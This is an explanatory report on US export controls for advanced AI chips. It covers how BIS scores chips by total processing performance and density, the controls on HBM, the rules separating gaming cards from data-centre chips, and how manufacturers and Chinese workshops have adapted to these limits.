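The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts rented computing power, kept the presumption but removed some of the ways to avoid it. The bureau wanted more oversight of companies in certain countries that have chips made in third countries.

Foundries and packagers can no longer use transistor counts to clear chips from designers in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to the National Law Review (2026). D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under an arms embargo. The change applies if either the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a foundry has to check both. This makes the association's question about subsidiaries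 more pressing.

BIS also now requires a licence for any 3A090.a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the foundry sends it. This appears to fill the gap left by the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded in the same document. The Singapore start-up would now need a licence or approval for its large chip even if all its customers were in Singapore, and it could no longer clear a 200 square millimetre version by counting transistors.

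Israel has a large chip design industry, but it is not in Group A:1 or A:5. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that its companies therefore cannot be authorised. The law firm expects immediate disruption for designers of advanced chips there unless they already have approval. A Taiwanese company with identical chips can carry on for now by letting its foundry report to BIS. Israeli designers can apply for approval, but a start-up waiting for its first product may not be able to wait through a long review.

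Chinese designers are in a harder position because BIS does not accept companies from arms-embargoed countries as approved or authorised designers. For example, TSMC makes Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 3 nm phone processor that measures about 109 square millimetres, or some 23 billion transistors by BIS's formula. An approved packager's attestation would have been enough for this chip under the 2025 rule, but TSMC now needs a licence for a chip like it. For Chinese designers, the first filter is now almost the blanket feature-size limit that BIS has avoided elsewhere, and licensing is the only relief.

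Two people told Reuters that TSMC immediately instructed staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless customers obtained American licences, and to generally limit these customers to 28 nm and 40 nm processes without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC and Samsung also suspended some deliveries of phone chips while they sought licences. The Financial Times, as cited by Exame, reported that officials would probably license consumer processors but that the wait could cause significant delays.

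*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments for non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. A source quoted in that report, and repeated in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), expected delays for "many emerging startups in many Asian nations" and mentioned chips for phones and self-driving cars. These accounts date from the first days of the rule, so they don't show how long the delays will last. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers would lose business.

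Chinese phone brands can still buy foreign-designed processors, so the rule affects far fewer devices than a limit on every chip would. It may also stop accelerators that slipped under the transistor limit. But the outcome now depends heavily on who owns the designer, which a foundry can't tell from its production line. TSMC's new guidance calls for checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. A Chinese buyer with a convincing front company in Taiwan could still try to pass as an authorised designer, and the foundry would have only the vetting form and its own enquiries to detect the deception.

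## How does a performance threshold single out AI chips?

Entry 3A090 on the American control list scores chips on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Both scores are based on how much arithmetic a chip can do, which its designer usually publishes so that customers can compare chips before they buy. Counting transistors gives only an estimate of this.

### Calculating the scores

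The basic step in AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count it as two operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore defines the first score as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates the chip can do per second, and the bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip contains several processors, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter keeps the highest result.

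The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a plain count of operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Exporters must use the theoretical peak, which BIS takes to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims. They leave out sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, which can double the speed on a datasheet. On Nvidia's chips, it works only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero.

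The second score is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area, in square millimetres, covers all the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means processes of about 16 nm and below. According to CSET, a BIS official said in a briefing that the area includes memory built into a die but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Exporters calculate both scores at the highest level of assembly, up to a whole circuit board, so a seller cannot get under a limit by mounting several weak chips on one board.

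Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, for example, lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, a figure that assumes sparsity. Removing that assumption halves the figure to 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result. At 64 bits, the format that scientific simulations use, the score is only about 4,300, so the exporter ignores it. Dividing 15,832 by the H100's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4.

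Either pair of conditions in a paragraph is enough to bring a chip under it:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Data-centre chips under 3A090.a need an ordinary licence, while those under 3A090.b can use a licence exception. To use the exception for China and other arms-embargoed destinations, exporters must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping and can ship only if it does not object. Chips not meant for data centres are covered only if their total processing performance is at least 4,800, and they also qualify for the exception.

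The scores below use manufacturers' published speeds and commonly reported die sizes, and are rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (data centre, 2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | outside |
| Nvidia A100 (data centre, 2020) | 4,990 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 (data centre, 2022) | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 (data centre, 2024) | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | outside |
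| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming, 2022) | 5,300 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, exception available |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D (gaming, 2023) | 4,710 | 609 | 7.7 | outside |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite (laptop, 2026) | 640 | not needed | not needed | outside |

The laptop figure counts only the processor's dedicated AI block, which does 80 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Including the graphics and general-purpose parts would raise the figure, though probably not to 1,600. Phone processors score even lower, so the thresholds exclude them by a wide margin without regulators having to check their intended use. Among consumer products, only the top gaming cards risk meeting the thresholds.

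### The 2022 rule and the slower links

The 2022 version of 3A090 used nearly the same performance score, and the limit was already 4,800. But it covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. These limits seem to have been chosen to cover the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and main links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

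Requiring both high performance and fast links made some sense, because frontier training depends on many chips working together, so a fast chip with slow links looked less worrying. The link test also spared gaming cards. The RTX 4090 was above the performance threshold of 4,800 when it went on sale in October 2022, but it exchanges data with the rest of the computer at only about 64 gigabytes a second.

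Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips while keeping the full TPP of the originals. CSIS gives the link speed as 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 300 for the H800, although other accounts put the H800 at 400 as well. The H800's TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the performance limit, but the chip escaped control because it did not meet the link-speed condition. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, but AI training hardly uses it.

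Link speed was also a poor thing to regulate because, as CSIS points out, manufacturers could understate it or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could change later.

### Why BIS added density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. The H800, A800 and RTX 4090 immediately came under control, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reported. BIS still had to deal with buyers who might build a powerful cluster from many chips that each scored below 4,800.

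The density threshold covers the kind of cut-down H100 described earlier. If a company split the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, but its density would still be 19.4, because performance and area would shrink in proportion.

To escape, the company would have to divide the design into ten chips, each scoring just under 1,600, the level below which density does not matter. A buyer would then need all ten to replace one H100, each with its own memory, packaging and power supply, and would have to connect ten times as many chips in a cluster. Substitution is still possible under the density test, but the permitted substitute is much smaller and the resulting cluster is more awkward to build.

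Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 without a density test would have caught old hardware such as Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip in 2017 with a TPP of 2,000. The V100 is made on a 12 nm process and measures 815 square millimetres, so its density is only 2.5. Matching one H100 would take eight V100s, which together draw about 2,400 watts, compared with the H100's 700. CSET describes density as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and processes do more work in less area and usually with less electricity. Old chips can be used for training, but the cost probably discourages anyone from buying them for it.

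The density threshold alone, however, would not exempt recent gaming cards. The RTX 3090 of 2020 has a TPP of about 2,280 and a density of 3.6, which would put it under 3A090.b if it were a data-centre chip. It is not covered because BIS also considers what the chip is for.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has a performance density of 5.92 if its silicon covers 811 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's largest single dies. BIS may have chosen the threshold that way. The lower floor of 1.6 in 3A090.b seems meant to stop designers from adding silicon just to reduce the density. Without it, a designer could take a chip with a TPP of 4,700 and attach dies that do very little, until the density fell below 3.2. With the floor, the density would have to fall below 1.6, which would take more than 2,900 square millimetres of silicon. Silicon from older planar processes would not help, because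 it does not count towards the area.

### Designing to the new limits

Nvidia again prepared chips for the Chinese market within a few weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* lists the specifications of three, the H20, L20 and L2, and describes the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

Each chip's TPP follows from the size of its die. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes 3A090 only if its density is below 3.2, so it needs more than 750 square millimetres of silicon. For the H20, Nvidia disabled enough of the H100's 814-square-millimetre die to bring the TPP down to 2,368. The L20 uses the RTX 4090's smaller die, 609 square millimetres, which limits its TPP to about 1,950 at that density. Its reported 8-bit speed of 239 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of 1,912. The L2's die is under 300 square millimetres, too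 small to stay below a density of 3.2 with a TPP of 1,600 or more, so Nvidia kept its TPP to about 1,540.

Only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies to gaming cards. Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, released in China in December 2023, by disabling about a tenth of the RTX 4090's processor cores. This lowered the TPP from about 5,300 to about 4,700. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and density (7.7) would fall well within 3A090.a.

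The 4090D has about 11% less arithmetic performance than the 4090, whereas the H20 has 85% less than the H100. Matching one H100's arithmetic performance takes nearly seven H20s, each with a full-size die and its own HBM, and together they use almost four times as much electricity. In this respect the 2023 limits did what BIS wanted, because Nvidia could no longer comply by adjusting a secondary feature and had to give up most of the H100's arithmetic performance.

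But once BIS stopped regulating the speed of links between chips, Nvidia could raise it again. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the A800's 400, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. This speed makes H20s easier to combine, an advantage that TPP doesn't measure.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told a defence forum in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as CSIS reports. But BIS did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

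### What TPP leaves out

TPP leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for memory, which for some work is much longer than the arithmetic takes.

To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second and the H100's 3.35, according to Tom's Hardware, so this takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic for the token, roughly 140 billion operations, takes the H20 about half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of one. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. SemiAnalysis estimated that one of the new China chips, presumably the H20, would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which is close to the difference in memory speed.

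The advantage disappears when an operator serves many people at once, because a single pass through memory can serve the whole group, while the arithmetic grows with each user. In this simplified example, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 users. It is also the bottleneck when the model reads a long prompt and in most of training.

A score based on arithmetic alone becomes a worse guide to a chip's usefulness over time, because memory limits more and more of what chips can do. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and found that 16-bit performance has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken about 3.3 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows elevenfold in five years and memory bandwidth grows less than threefold.

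### The control on high-bandwidth memory

BIS responded in December 2024 by controlling HBM itself, under a new paragraph, 3A090.c. BIS (2024) justified the control by saying that HBM supplies the capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. The control most directly affects Chinese chip designers, who may have a good processor but lack the memory to go with it. CSIS notes that only three companies made nearly all the world's HBM in 2023, so there were few sellers to monitor.

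The test is memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. If the stack sits in a package, the package's bandwidth and area are used instead. Any memory with a density above 2 needs a licence for arms-embargoed destinations, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by departing from the industry's HBM standard.

The threshold for memory bandwidth density separates controlled products from consumer goods more cleanly than any other in 3A090. A typical HBM3 stack delivers about 820 gigabytes a second from some 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre. Each memory chip on an RTX 4090 delivers 84 gigabytes a second from a package of 168 square millimetres, or 0.5 per square millimetre. Memory for phones and laptops is in the same range or lower. Hardly any household device contains HBM, so BIS did not have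 to ask about intended use or add an exemption for gaming.

Accounts differ on which generation of high-bandwidth memory the control starts with. CSIS says HBM2E, and Del Sozzo and colleagues likewise say that the older HBM2 generally seems to be permitted. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024) puts the threshold at HBM2. The arithmetic supports Covington, since an ordinary HBM2 stack delivers 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimetres, a density of 2.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which is above the threshold. The confusion may come from a licence exception for memory with a density below 3.3.

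That exception exists because companies often send memory to Asian packaging plants, some of them in China, that mount it beside a processor. Only suppliers based in the United States or certain allied countries can use the exception. They must sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packager. If the packager is not American or allied, the finished chips must return to the supplier, which counts their memory stacks. If the count is off by more than 1%, the supplier cannot ship more memory until it explains the discrepancy. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

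The control does not apply to HBM already built into a processor, because BIS reasoned that the controls on the finished product cover that case. A Korean company could not send loose HBM3 to China without a licence, but Nvidia could still send 96 gigabytes of it inside every H20. To prevent evasion, the control does cover memory attached to a logic chip that acts only as its controller.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since started to consider the memory bandwidth of finished chips as well. Its January 2026 policy for China offers case-by-case review only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

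### Server processors above the limit

A performance score can also catch chips that regulators did not have in mind. CSET checked more than 900 products in 2024 and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors, which are general-purpose CPUs for ordinary servers, appeared to fall under 3A090.b. Three Prodigy processors from Tachyum and Tesla's D1 seemed to need a full licence. The D1 is not really an unintended catch, since Tesla built it to train AI for its cars.

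CSET argues that BIS probably did not intend to control CPUs, or did not expect them to get this fast for some years. BIS's list of examples for 3A090 includes GPUs, neural processors and several others, but not general-purpose processors, which BIS did mention in a separate, much weaker control.

Intel's Xeon server CPUs can score high on total processing performance (TPP) because Intel added circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, which let servers run AI models without a separate accelerator. CSET calculates a CPU's TPP by multiplying the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores, the clock speed and the bit length. The Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations a cycle, and runs at about 2.9 gigahertz with all cores busy. It can therefore do about 380 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 3,040. Its two dies cover about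 1,530 square millimetres, so its performance density (TPP divided by die area) is 2.0, inside the range for 3A090.b. Without the added circuits, its TPP would be roughly an eighth as high.

Even the inputs to this calculation are uncertain. CPU makers rarely publish the operations-per-second figure that the rule depends on, and CSET complains that BIS has not said whether to use a CPU's normal clock speed or its faster "boost" speed. Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, an ordinary server processor released in September 2024, scores about 4,200 at its base speed of 2.0 gigahertz and about 6,700 at its all-core boost of 3.2 gigahertz. Only the higher score would put it under 3A090.a, and BIS's instruction to use the theoretical maximum suggests using that one.

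Exempting CPUs would carry some risk. Alibaba's cloud business has advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and CSET notes that every model running on a CPU frees an accelerator for developing new ones. CSET also expects Intel and AMD to respond to controls as Nvidia did, by disabling the matrix-multiplication circuits in versions for China. This would have little effect on most buyers, who use CPUs mainly for other work. The larger commercial risk is that Chinese customers, fearing the next revision of the rules, switch to domestic processors anyway. Intel earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023.

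### Does a fixed number have to drift into consumer products?

In the 1990s the United States controlled computer exports by a score called MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, but ordinary machines kept catching up with the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer that the government would not let it export freely. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, nearly doubled the level at which general-purpose processors could use a licence exception, from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the score.

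In 2022 BIS added a lighter control for weaker chips, 3A991.p, which applied to any chip capable of at least 8 trillion operations a second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. The processor in that year's iPhone 14 Pro could perform about 17 trillion. A limit that low covers most new phones, but BIS could accept this because the control mainly required licences for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

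Consumer products have only just begun to reach the 4,800 limit. The table compares Nvidia's leading data-centre chip with its best gaming card in each generation.

| Period | Data-centre chip | TPP | Gaming card | TPP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | V100 | 2,000 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1,800 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | A100 | 5,000 | RTX 3090 | 2,300 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | H100 | 15,800 | RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 3.0 |
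| 2025 | B300 | 56,000 | RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.3 |

The best gaming card's TPP has doubled about every three and a half years. Only the most expensive card in each of the last two generations is above the 4,800 threshold. The second-best card went from 3,100 (RTX 4080) to about 3,600 (RTX 5080). At that rate, the second-best card would cross the threshold in about two more generations, around 2029.

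Laptop processors are further below the thresholds, but their performance is rising faster. The AI block in Qualcomm's laptop chips went from 45 trillion operations a second in 2024 to 80 trillion in 2026. At that pace it would reach a TPP of 1,600 on its own around 2029 and 4,800 around 2033. The lower limits do not apply to chips outside data centres, so the exemption gives laptops several more years before they reach a limit. These projections are rough, and laptop makers may decide that such chips would drain the battery for too little benefit.

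Manufacturers can also keep a consumer chip below the limit by restricting its AI arithmetic. When the RTX 5090 came out in 2025, Nvidia sold a Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, with the same number of graphics cores but a TPP of about 4,750. Games depend less on that kind of arithmetic than AI models do, so a card can improve for players while its TPP stays the same. This will stop working if games come to rely on AI, and many already use it to generate part of the picture.

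A fixed limit also gets stricter relative to the leading chips as they improve. When the H20's specifications appeared in late 2023, it had about a seventh of the H100's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that by 2025 the best American chip, the B300, was 23.6 times as powerful as the H20, though BIS had not changed the thresholds in between. Part of this gap comes from the formula, because the B300 scores highest with 4-bit numbers, which are more useful for running models than for training them.

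The performance gap between data-centre chips and gaming cards is therefore widening faster than gaming cards are approaching the limit. In 2018 no TPP threshold could have separated the two, since the best gaming card scored nearly as high as the best data-centre chip. By 2025 BIS could have set a limit several times higher than 4,800 and still covered Nvidia's leading accelerators without restricting any gaming cards.

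## How do the rules tell a gaming card from a data-centre chip?

The RTX 5080, Nvidia's second-best gaming card, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3,600. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and density would need a licence, but a distributor can ship the RTX 5080 to a shop in Shanghai without telling BIS. This is because Note 2 to entry 3A090 excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

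### What counts as evidence

A chip can come under the control by being either designed or marketed for data centres. A card built for games loses its exemption if its maker's brochure offers it for server racks. CSET expects BIS and companies' lawyers to look for features that mainly data centres need, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and to read press releases and datasheets. Advertising a card for AI doesn't necessarily mean marketing it for data centres, since Nvidia promotes its gaming cards for running AI models on home PCs.

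The exporter usually classifies its own product and is responsible for any mistake, though it can ask BIS for a formal classification first. For a card scoring between 1,600 and 4,800, where the purpose test matters most, no official has to see the datasheet before the card ships. This gap is limited because only a handful of companies design such cards, and they advertise them publicly.

### Two cards with the same silicon

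Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, and its L40S, a data-centre card, both use the AD102 die. The table compares them with the H100 and the RTX Pro 6000, a newer card for design and engineering workstations. The scores are rounded.

| | RTX 4090 | L40S | RTX Pro 6000 (workstation) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 5,300 | 5,900 | 8,000 | 15,800 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 48 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| High-bandwidth memory | no | no | no | yes |
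| Dedicated links to other chips | no | no | no | yes |
| Display outputs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fans on the card | yes | no | yes | no |

The RTX 4090 and the L40S both score above 4,800, so 3A090.a covers both and Note 2 cannot exempt either. The next test is what each chip is sold for. Nvidia sells the L40S for data centres, so a shipment to China needs an ordinary licence. Under its January 2026 policy, BIS can review such an application case by case, because the L40S is well below the policy's limits on performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 for games, so an exporter can use a licence exception after notifying BIS.

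The gap widens just below 4,800. The 4090D, a gaming card at about 4,700, needs no permission, while the L20, a data-centre card with the same die, had to stay near 1,900. The purpose test therefore allows a gaming card on this die about two and a half times the computing power of a data-centre card.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to this difference in January 2024. It argued that if a non-data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 is harmless enough to leave uncontrolled, there is no security reason to refuse the licence exception to a data-centre chip with a similar TPP. Density makes no difference to the gaming card, so the association saw no reason for a density of 5.92 to decide whether the data-centre chip gets the exception. The argument is fair if only the silicon is considered. But it equally supports restricting the gaming card, and it doesn't account for the server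 cooling, software and support that come with a data-centre product.

Even people who follow these products closely find the rules hard to read. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) corrects an earlier version, which had suggested that a government document would stop sales of the 4090D because the card exceeded a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops". Nvidia explained that this limit applies to whole computer systems, not individual cards.

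### A licence exception that shops cannot use

The exception for gaming cards above 4,800 has had two parts since April 2024. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers arms-embargoed destinations, Macau, and companies headquartered in those places. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers the rest of the world and requires no notice. According to BIS, both require a written purchase order, and neither overrides the separate licence requirements for listed companies or military users.

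The headquarters condition closed a gap in the original version. In 2023 CSET concluded that an exporter could send an RTX 4090 to a ByteDance subsidiary in Britain without a licence. The later version would require the exporter to notify BIS, because ByteDance has its headquarters in China.

BIS and other agencies review each notice during the 25 days before the first shipment. The exporter states the card's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth, attaches a datasheet showing how its maker designed and marketed it, and lists the buyer's other approvals from the past year. If the cards are for a computing cluster, the exporter also gives the total TPP of the finished cluster and states whether outsiders will use it, for example through a cloud service. BIS added the cluster questions after issuing its first instructions in December 2023, so notices now cover the buyer's intended use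 as well as the designer's.

BIS can still refuse approval. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), it declined to publish a list of eligible chips because it also considers the buyer, the use and the quantity. An approval is valid only for the exporter that obtained it. According to BIS's filing guidance, *License exceptions*, each notice can name only one end user and "a distributor may not be a party".

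The last condition effectively bans retail sales of gaming cards. Nvidia supplies card makers, which sell to distributors, which supply shops. A shop in Shenzhen would need its supplier to file a notice for each gamer, who would then have to wait 25 days. The exception could work for an animation studio that orders fifty cards directly. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia has been unable to sell the ordinary RTX 4090 in China.

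The Semiconductor Industry Association called the notice "effectively a new license requirement". It asked BIS to review each product and buyer once and then accept annual reports, as it does for encryption products. BIS has since granted part of this request by letting one notice cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same buyer, with the quantity based on the exporter's estimate of future sales.

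### Phones and laptops for embargoed countries

A separate exception for consumer communications devices has little to do with gaming cards. It applies only to Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Syria, where American rules require licences for many ordinary goods. It does not cover China because exporters can already send ordinary phones and laptops there without a licence.

The BIS text in force at the end of 2025 lets exporters send consumer computers, tablets, phones, monitors and printers to all four countries. It allows a longer list for Cuba and Syria only, including routers, basic graphics cards and the weaker chips in entry 3A991.p. Chips in 3A090 are on neither list, so the exception doesn't cover the RTX 4090. The exception also depends on the recipient. In Russia, for instance, private individuals and independent non-governmental organisations can receive the goods, but ministers, defence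 ministry staff and editors at state media cannot.

This exception defines "consumer" by how a product is sold, not by its performance or its maker's intentions. The public must be able to buy the item from stock at retail, without restriction, in a shop, by post, by phone or online. The buyer must also be able to install it without much help from the supplier.

### The 2023 request for a better definition

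When BIS introduced the purpose test, it asked the public how to define more precisely which chips are "not designed or marketed" for data centres, and how to cover only chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems.

The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested an exclusion for mass-market chips that uses almost the same retail definition as the consumer exception. Exporters could apply it easily, but as worded it has no performance limit. An RTX 4090 would no longer fall under 3A090 at all, and neither might a workstation card with more memory than an H100. Sellers could also qualify a product by listing it in an online shop. The association left the choice of technical criteria to one of BIS's advisory committees.

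It also wanted BIS to define "datacenter", and proposed defining it as a facility that offers "shared access to applications and data" over a complex network. The aim was to separate places where many customers train models from the smaller computers that run finished models in shops, factories and offices. But a university department's server room also gives many people shared access. The association's other idea, a limit on computing power like the one BIS uses to define a supercomputer, would handle that case better.

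Tim Fist and co-authors' *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, examines BIS's definition of a data-centre chip and concludes that telling data-centre chips from consumer ones is "to some extent intractable". It also points out that developers can build many specialised models, for tasks such as image classification, fairly cheaply on gaming cards, which a better definition would not prevent.

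*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends keeping the purpose test for now because chip designers could get around a precise technical classification. The institute knew of no proposal that would work, but it would still like BIS to replace the test with a technical one eventually.

### Would any technical marker work?

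High-bandwidth memory (HBM) looks like the most promising test, since hardly any consumer device contains it. But a test based on HBM alone would exempt the L40S, a data-centre card which lacks HBM but has a higher TPP than the RTX 4090. It could also restrict gaming cards if their makers went back to HBM. AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card from 2019, had 16 gigabytes of it.

Ranking cards by memory puts them in the wrong order, since the workstation version of the RTX Pro 6000 has more than the H100. A limit between 32 and 48 gigabytes would separate today's gaming cards from the L40S, but it would also restrict cards that film editors and engineers use, along with some desktop computers whose main processor and graphics share a large pool of memory.

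Fast links between chips are important for training, and CSET gives a connection socket as an example of a data-centre feature. But the L40S, a data-centre chip, has no such links, while the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, had a connector for joining two cards. Designers can also easily slow the links to pass a test, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

Shape and cooling distinguish the L40S from the RTX 4090 quite well. The L40S takes up two slots and relies on the server's fans, while a typical RTX 4090 takes up three or more and has its own fans. But these are features of the card, and Nvidia sells its graphics chips to companies that build the cards. An inspector can't check slot width or cooling on a chip that has not yet been built into a card.

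Display outputs are the weakest marker of a gaming card. The H100 has none because it isn't used to drive monitors, but the L40S, also a data-centre card, has four, and a designer could add one to any accelerator for very little money.

Nvidia's licence for its consumer driver software already prohibits use in data centres. IAPS lists this among the practical obstacles to building large systems from gaming cards, along with awkward card shapes and limited support. The clause is weak evidence of a chip's purpose, since a company could put the same clause in the licence for a chip it expects to end up in servers. IAPS proposes that makers also cancel the warranty and withhold software updates when they suspect that a data centre in a country of concern is using consumer cards. This would cause a large buyer some difficulty, if the maker could find out where the cards had gone.

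Combining the markers doesn't help much. Of the features in the table, only memory size and cooling separate the L40S from the RTX 4090, and buyers can change both after export.

The purpose test has its own weakness, because a company could in principle sell an AI chip as a gaming card. So far Nvidia has had a commercial reason not to, since it charges far more for data-centre products. IAPS notes that the company has deliberately limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. The institute warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only product American companies could sell in China. Even then, the limit of 4,800 would cap a disguised chip's performance.

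### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Chinese workshops run businesses converting gaming cards into something close to data-centre cards. A technician moves the graphics chip to a new circuit board with room for more memory, then installs modified firmware so that the card recognises the extra memory. A 24-gigabyte card typically has twelve memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, and putting chips on both sides of the new board doubles the total to 48 gigabytes. The memory delivers data no faster, because each pair of chips shares one channel. The TPP also stays the same.

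The extra memory matters because a model with 40 billion one-byte weights fits in 48 gigabytes but not in 24. Some workshops also change the card's shape so that it fits in a server. An RTX 4090 with both changes has the same die, memory size and approximate dimensions as an L40S. IAPS puts the price of a high-end consumer card at less than a tenth of a data-centre GPU's, which helps explain why workshops do this.

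GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation first released as a video, describes independent repair shops that modify cards by hand and middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers. The shops also salvage chips from the dead circuit boards of restricted cards. Counting working cards would therefore miss part of the supply, because a chip can outlast its original card. GamersNexus found that people in China regard the trade as an ordinary market. The number of rebuilt cards is unknown.

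BIS has few ways to stop the conversions. The card matched its datasheet when it left the exporter, and the notice requirement does not cover later transfers within China. Cutting a card's memory before export also does little to prevent conversion, as Nvidia's latest Chinese gaming card shows.

### The newest cards

Nvidia's 2025 version of the RTX 5090 for China, the RTX 5090D, kept the original's 32 gigabytes of memory. Later that year Nvidia replaced it with the 5090D V2, which has 24 gigabytes and a narrower connection to its memory, 384 bits instead of 512, according to Telepolis' Polish report *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA*. The published thresholds for gaming cards don't mention memory. Telepolis says Nvidia cut the memory to make the card less attractive to AI companies, and reports that workshops soon offered the V2 with 48 gigabytes.

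Chinese customs then added the card to its list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, during President Trump's state visit, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The Financial Times cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. Beijing gave no official reason, but it has been pressing its AI companies to buy domestic chips, and AI developers as well as gamers had been using the card.

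In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a professional card Nvidia had made for Chinese servers. The RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 6000 use the same die, which measures about 750 square millimetres. A data-centre card on that die must have a TPP below 2,400 to escape 3A090, half the limit for a gaming card.

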